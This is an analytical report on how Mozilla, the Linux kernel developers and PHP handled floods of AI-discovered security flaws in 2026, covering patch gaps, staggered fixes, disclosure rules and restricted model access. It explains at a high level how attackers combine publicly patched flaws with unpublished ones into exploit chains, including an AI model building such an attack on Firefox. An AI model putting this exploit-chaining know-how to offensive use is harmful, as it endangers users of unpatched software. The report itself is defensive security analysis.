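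Companies can be much slower, because some test updates before sending them to employees. Cornelißen advises them to measure how long a browser update takes to reach their machines, since attackers have that long to exploit the flaws it fixes. If Mozilla staggered fixes enough to protect an organisation that takes two months to update, everyone else's browsers would go unrepaired for far too long.

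Delaying a fix leaves users vulnerable for longer. In the example, all users could have had the fix for B on day 8, but they don't get it until day 15. If someone else has already found B, that person has another week to exploit it. Mozilla does not want the plan to slow down its fixes, according to Antipov, so it will need a schedule that adds little delay.

Mozilla could alternate, publishing sandbox fixes one week and fixes for page processes the next. If engineers finish fixes at random times, a fix waits three and a half days on average with weekly publication, and seven days if each category is published every second week. The extra three and a half days would be small compared with Mozilla's six-week target for high-severity flaws, and Mozilla could make exceptions for flaws that attackers had started to use.

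The most serious weakness of staggering the fixes is that it does not protect against an attacker who has privately found a sandbox escape. That attacker needs only a flaw in a page process, which each public fix for such a flaw may reveal, and can still use the sandbox escape whatever Mozilla publishes.

In one such case, from Epoch AI's experiment, GLM 5.3 attacked the most recent versions of Firefox by combining a flaw revealed by a public fix with an unpublished one it had found itself. The attack would probably have worked even if Mozilla had already been staggering its fixes. Attacks on the earlier versions may have relied on public fixes alone, and staggering would be more likely to stop those.

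How much the plan achieves therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker who learns about a flaw in a page process to find a sandbox escape as well. If Mozilla's searches with the strongest models remove most of the escapes that weaker models could find, the attacker will usually fail. If such escapes remain common, the attacker can find one in a day or two, and the schedule hardly matters. Holley argues that defenders can find all of Firefox's flaws. Even if they never do, their searches help if they make unpublished flaws too scarce for most attackers to find one during the patch gap.

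Researchers could check whether that is happening by repeating Epoch AI's test, giving GLM 5.3 the same budget and measuring how often it compromises Firefox 159 and later versions. They could also compare a period when Mozilla publishes fixes for both layers together with one when it staggers them. Without such a test, staggering is supported by sound reasoning about chains but not by measurements of its benefit.

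### What had changed by early December

Mozilla is using the faster schedule. Firefox 161 was out by 25 November, about two weeks after Firefox 160. That day, Gonzales (2026) advised readers in *Firefox 161 Security Update* to restart the browser and then check that they had the right version. Two ESR versions also received security updates.

Ament and colleagues report that Google has also moved Chrome to weekly updates, but they doubt a week is short enough for either browser. Their model needed less than two days, and a well-prepared attacker might be faster. They worry more about router software and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months.

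When Antipov described staggering on 31 October, it was still a plan with no start date. It requires Mozilla to coordinate several parts of its development process, and it was not in Mozilla's guide for fixing security bugs in mid-November. Even with a perfect schedule, there would be some gap between the public fix and the updated browser, because a browser needs a few days of testing before release.

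### What the patch gap means for the 81 fixes

Mozilla was landing fixes for flaws found by OpenAI's researchers during the weeks that Epoch AI studied. Firefox 158 fixed six of these flaws, and more may have been among the 167 security patches that *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) counted in Firefox 159. Some of the public changes available to GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, may therefore have come from OpenAI's search with the stronger GPT-6 Cyber.

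A large batch increases the number of possible chains. Suppose, for illustration, that 75 of the 81 flaws gave an attacker control of a page's process and the other six were sandbox escapes. There would be 450 ways (75 × 6) to pair one of each. Many pairs would not work in practice, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, but an attacker would need only one working pair.

The order of the fixes then matters, because repairing all six sandbox escapes first would break all 450 pairs, while repairing six of the other flaws first would leave 414. Starting with the escapes would remove the most dangerous combinations with a few fixes, provided that Mozilla kept the 75 other flaws private until users had the update. But those 75 would stay unfixed for longer, and an attacker who already had a sandbox escape from elsewhere could use any of them.

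A fix can also help attackers find flaws that it does not repair. Most of the flaws credited to OpenAI in Firefox 154 and 158 are in the code that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly. If a patch adds a missing check to the compiler, an attacker can ask a model to look for the same mistake nearby, as Mozilla's engineers do. When several of the 81 flaws share a cause or are close together in the code, publishing the fix for one can help attackers find the others before they are fixed.

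It is safer for Mozilla to fix similar flaws in the same layer together, because the first patch could otherwise expose the rest, and to fix flaws in different layers separately, so that attackers cannot combine them. This is harder with a batch of 81 than with a single report, because some fixes take weeks longer than others and engineers may not know at first that two flaws are related.

Mozilla began releasing fixes before OpenAI's announcement instead of waiting until all 81 were ready. Waiting would have avoided some of these problems, but it would have left every user exposed to every flaw until the slowest fix was finished, and then given attackers one very large set of public changes to study. Each release made the people who installed it safer, but those who put off updating faced a growing list of flaws that anyone could look up in the source code.

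## October to December 2026: AI-found flaws in Linux and PHP

In the autumn of 2026, developers of the Linux kernel and PHP, a programming language for websites, also had to deal with serious flaws that AI had helped to find. Neither project has an owner comparable to Mozilla, which controls nearly every step between a report about Firefox and the user's updated browser. Comparing them with Firefox helps to separate the effect of the AI reports from that of Mozilla's own work.

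### OpenAI's reports to the Linux developers

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel produced exploits and proposed patches for 948 flaws. The system reproduced the flaws within 30 hours in mid-October, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026).

Reporting the flaws took much longer, because OpenAI's process requires security researchers to review each exploit, patch and proposed severity first. By early November, roughly three weeks after the run, 304 of the 948 critical findings had reached the kernel's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept. OpenAI planned to send the rest gradually.

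The maintainers then have to review everything again, partly because a patch can break something on a type of computer OpenAI's researchers did not test.

OpenAI wrote that the maintainers were "moving quickly". By the end of the study, developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of the kernel, were preparing fixes for another 43 and were discussing 299 more in public, according to gagarin0's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), a summary on the Russian site Linux.org.ru. If all 403 were among the 948 flaws found, about 545 were not yet public.

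These figures include work by other researchers and developers, so they do not show how many of OpenAI's reports or patches the maintainers accepted. They do suggest that other people had found some of the same flaws.

### The kernel's rules for AI-found flaws

By the start of December, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, had accepted a revision of the kernel's instructions for reporting security flaws. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the revised instructions. The largest change only reorders existing text, so parts of the procedure may already have applied when OpenAI sent its first reports.

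Under the instructions, reporters should treat any flaw found with AI as public from the start. They should post the fix on the kernel's open mailing lists without explaining how to exploit the flaw, and privately send the maintainers the full report and the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the flaw).

The developers' reason is that when AI finds a flaw, several researchers tend to find it within a day. Attackers may well have found it too, in which case secrecy mainly delays the fix. A fix sent privately also misses the automated tests and reviews that public fixes go through.

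Epoch AI advises the opposite, which is to keep fixes private until they are ready for users. Publishing fixes early suits the kernel better than it would suit Firefox, because many companies ship their own versions of Linux and developers cannot easily share a fix with all of them while keeping it secret from everyone else.

The kernel developers also limit new reporters to one report until someone confirms that it is in good shape. Those who send more without waiting may get no reply. The developers are also likely to drop a report if the reporter doesn't answer their questions within seven days. In February, by contrast, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send its findings in bulk.

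The caution is understandable because kernel developers receive so much AI-generated work. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported in September that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had published a graph showing a steep rise in kernel CVEs. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reported that maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed".

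In November Torvalds saw a first sign of relief, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Alexei Starovoitov leads work on eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. He had told Torvalds that eBPF fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

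The same week, Lorenzo Stoakes, an Arm employee who maintains parts of the Linux kernel, stopped offering reviews of other parts. Stoakes told The Register that AI-generated work had grown from a weekly occurrence to "half of what I see in review".

Torvalds and Stoakes were talking about AI-generated work in general, so their comments are weak evidence about the quality of OpenAI's reports. Human review and a working exploit should make a report much easier to trust. But even an excellent report takes a maintainer's time, and OpenAI had hundreds more to send.

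### PHP2Shell

PHP runs on web servers, where it builds pages and handles what visitors submit. An estimated 70% of websites use it, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers audited PHP with models from OpenAI and Google and reported two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell. *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical RCEs* (Reyes, 2026) credits the security company watchTowr with finding them. Both flaws let an attacker run code on a server over the internet without logging in, and both scored 9.2 out of 10 on the CVSS scale.

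PHP2Shell was more urgent than a typical high-severity flaw in Firefox. Someone attacking Firefox has to wait for a user to open a page, and usually needs a sandbox escape as well. With PHP2Shell, an attacker could choose a vulnerable server and attack it directly. The Linux flaws OpenAI found are only useful to someone who can already run programs on the machine, but an attacker who had broken in through PHP might use one to take full control.

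The plan was to keep the details secret under an embargo until the fixes were ready, but the embargo broke early, according to Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near* (2026) reported that PHP's developers warned the public on 20 October that emergency patches were coming. They planned to release the patches at 14:00 UTC the next day.

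Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before fixes were in place, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, which made them harder to attack but also kept out ordinary visitors.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was around 17 October, three days before PHP's public warning. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies had seen attempts before the patches came out. The first attacker may have learned of the flaws from a leak or found them independently, perhaps with AI.

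PHP released the fixes on 21 October, but website operators had to install them. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Digital Matters considered sites on PHP 8.1 and older the hardest to protect. OffSeq, a service that tracks security threats, lists emergency patches for three of these older versions, but operators still had to find and install them.

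Accounts of the damage differ. Fadilpašić's *PHP releases emergency fixes* (2026) reported that some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them, which does not mean the hackers got in. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but that there were no reports of mass exploitation.

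OffSeq goes further and lists confirmed attacks on real systems, including devices made by the security company Palo Alto Networks. If it is right, some victims may not have known they were running PHP. OffSeq also estimates that millions of servers remained vulnerable after the patches.

The lack of reported mass attacks does not show that the fears were exaggerated. Quick patching and restricted access may have prevented attacks, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit reliably than people expected. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed.

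Two days after the PHP2Shell patches, someone disclosed CVE-2026-115560, another flaw that can let an attacker run code on a server. This time PHP's developers did not issue an emergency fix, according to *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026). OffSeq notes that the flaw affects only servers with unusual settings, which may explain the decision. On 19 November, 27 days after the disclosure, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a fix was about to arrive.

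### What depended on Mozilla

The table compares the three projects. It is unclear how much experience the PHP developers had with AI reports or what evidence the researchers gave them.

| | Firefox | Linux kernel | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid staff | Mozilla has its own security and engineering teams | Companies employ many maintainers, but no single employer directs them | A foundation pays some developers |
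| Experience with AI reports | Own experiments, then large batches from February | Heavy flow of reports and patches during 2026 | Unclear |
| Evidence supplied | Repeatable tests and proposed fixes | Exploits and proposed fixes | Unclear |
| Secrecy before the fix | Report private, but fix public before release | Fix public at once, reproducer private | Embargo until release, which broke early |
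| Delivery to users | Usually two to four weeks, through Firefox's own updates | Each Linux distributor ships its own update | Emergency release, which operators or hosting companies install |

OpenAI gave the Linux developers much the same package as it gave Mozilla, and had working exploits as well, so the quality of its reports did not depend on Mozilla.

Mozilla's severity ratings provided an outside check on OpenAI's count of 81 Firefox vulnerabilities. For Linux, OpenAI proposes the severity ratings itself, and the total of 948 comes from its own tests. An exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is real, but by early November the maintainers had publicly dealt with fewer than half of the 948.

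Mozilla could also reassign staff to the work, as it did when Anthropic's reports arrived in February. Nobody can reassign the kernel's maintainers like this, because they work for many employers or as volunteers. Paying maintainers is not enough by itself, since Stoakes has a full-time job at Arm and was still overloaded.

The biggest difference between Firefox and Linux is how fixes reach users. Once Mozilla releases a fix, Firefox can download it and needs only a restart. A kernel fix has to pass from the main version of Linux to distributors (the companies and projects that package Linux for users) and then to each machine. Some distributors are speeding up. Canonical, which makes the popular Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle in September, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Firefox switched to two-week releases the same month, but Canonical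 can speed up only its own step in delivering kernel fixes.

Fixes for shared components take even longer to deliver. InternetUA reported that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber and other models to build and test exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a data compression library. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, is one of many programs that include Brotli. When Brotli's developers fix a flaw, the makers of programs that contain their own copy of the library have to update that copy too.

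### The dispute over restricted access

OpenAI searched Firefox and Linux with a model that most people cannot use. It restricts such models so that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. When OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme in June, it promised to give defenders these models with "appropriate access, governance, and human oversight" (The Hacker News, 2026). Only about 30 partners could use the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber at that time, according to CyberMaterial. Anthropic had also limited Mythos Preview to selected partners.

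The best evidence for this policy comes from Firefox. Mozilla released its fixes for the 271 Mythos Preview findings in April, and by mid-May GPT-5.5, a model of similar skill, was generally available. This short head start let Mozilla remove many flaws before attackers could search for them with a comparable model. The fixes protected everyone who updated Firefox, whether or not they had access to Mythos Preview.

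Critics object that restrictions let a few companies decide who gets protected first. Kroah-Hartman made a similar argument about lists of organisations that hear about a flaw before the public does. Open-source software runs all over the world, so almost everyone could claim a place on such a list. Kroah-Hartman also argued that "all early-disclosure lists are leaks".

Choosing partners for early access to an AI model poses a similar problem, although those partners still have to find the flaws. A company that admits 30 partners largely decides whose software gets the first thorough search. Firefox's roughly 200 million users benefit if Mozilla is one of them, but a small company with its own private software gets nothing from a search of Firefox.

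Another objection is that the head start is short. Barry estimates that the best open-weight model is only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber work. In a small test by Davi Ottenheimer, cheaper models matched some of Mythos Preview's findings. If several researchers find the same flaw within a day, as the kernel's developers say, the first to find it cannot expect to be the only one who knows about it for long. That may be less true of flaws that only the strongest models can find.

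Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is the strongest evidence for the critics. After months of searches with restricted models, Firefox still had at least one flaw that an open model, GLM 5.3, could find, and the public fixes from those searches may have helped the model build its attacks.

Supporters can reply that wider access would have given attackers these abilities sooner. The security company VulnCheck warned in October that AI lets people with little technical skill find vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News' report on the Linux run. Developers are already struggling with the number of flaws people find. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 10,740 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in August, up from 5,045 in January. Giving everyone a stronger model would probably reveal flaws faster than developers could fix them.

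The value of a head start therefore depends on whether developers fix the flaws and users install the fixes before attackers catch up. Firefox has a good chance, because Mozilla aims to fix high-severity flaws within six weeks and usually releases the fixes two to four weeks later. That adds up to ten weeks at most, well under six months.

Linux developers may not fix all 948 flaws before an open model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber arrives. If they made all 61 fixes in the main version in the three weeks after OpenAI's run, fixing the other 887 flaws at the same pace would take about ten months, until September 2027. Such a model could arrive a few months before then. This estimate is rough because some of the fixes may predate the run and the pace could change as OpenAI sends more reports. It also leaves out the time users need to install the fixes. According to gagarin0, OpenAI's search covered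 only about 7% of the kernel's code.

OpenAI has tried to address the shortage of people. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme with the security company Trail of Bits in which engineers review AI findings before open-source maintainers see them, and then help write patches. Projects can benefit without access to the restricted model. OpenAI and its partners still need to decide which projects to help first, and maintainers have to approve the patches.
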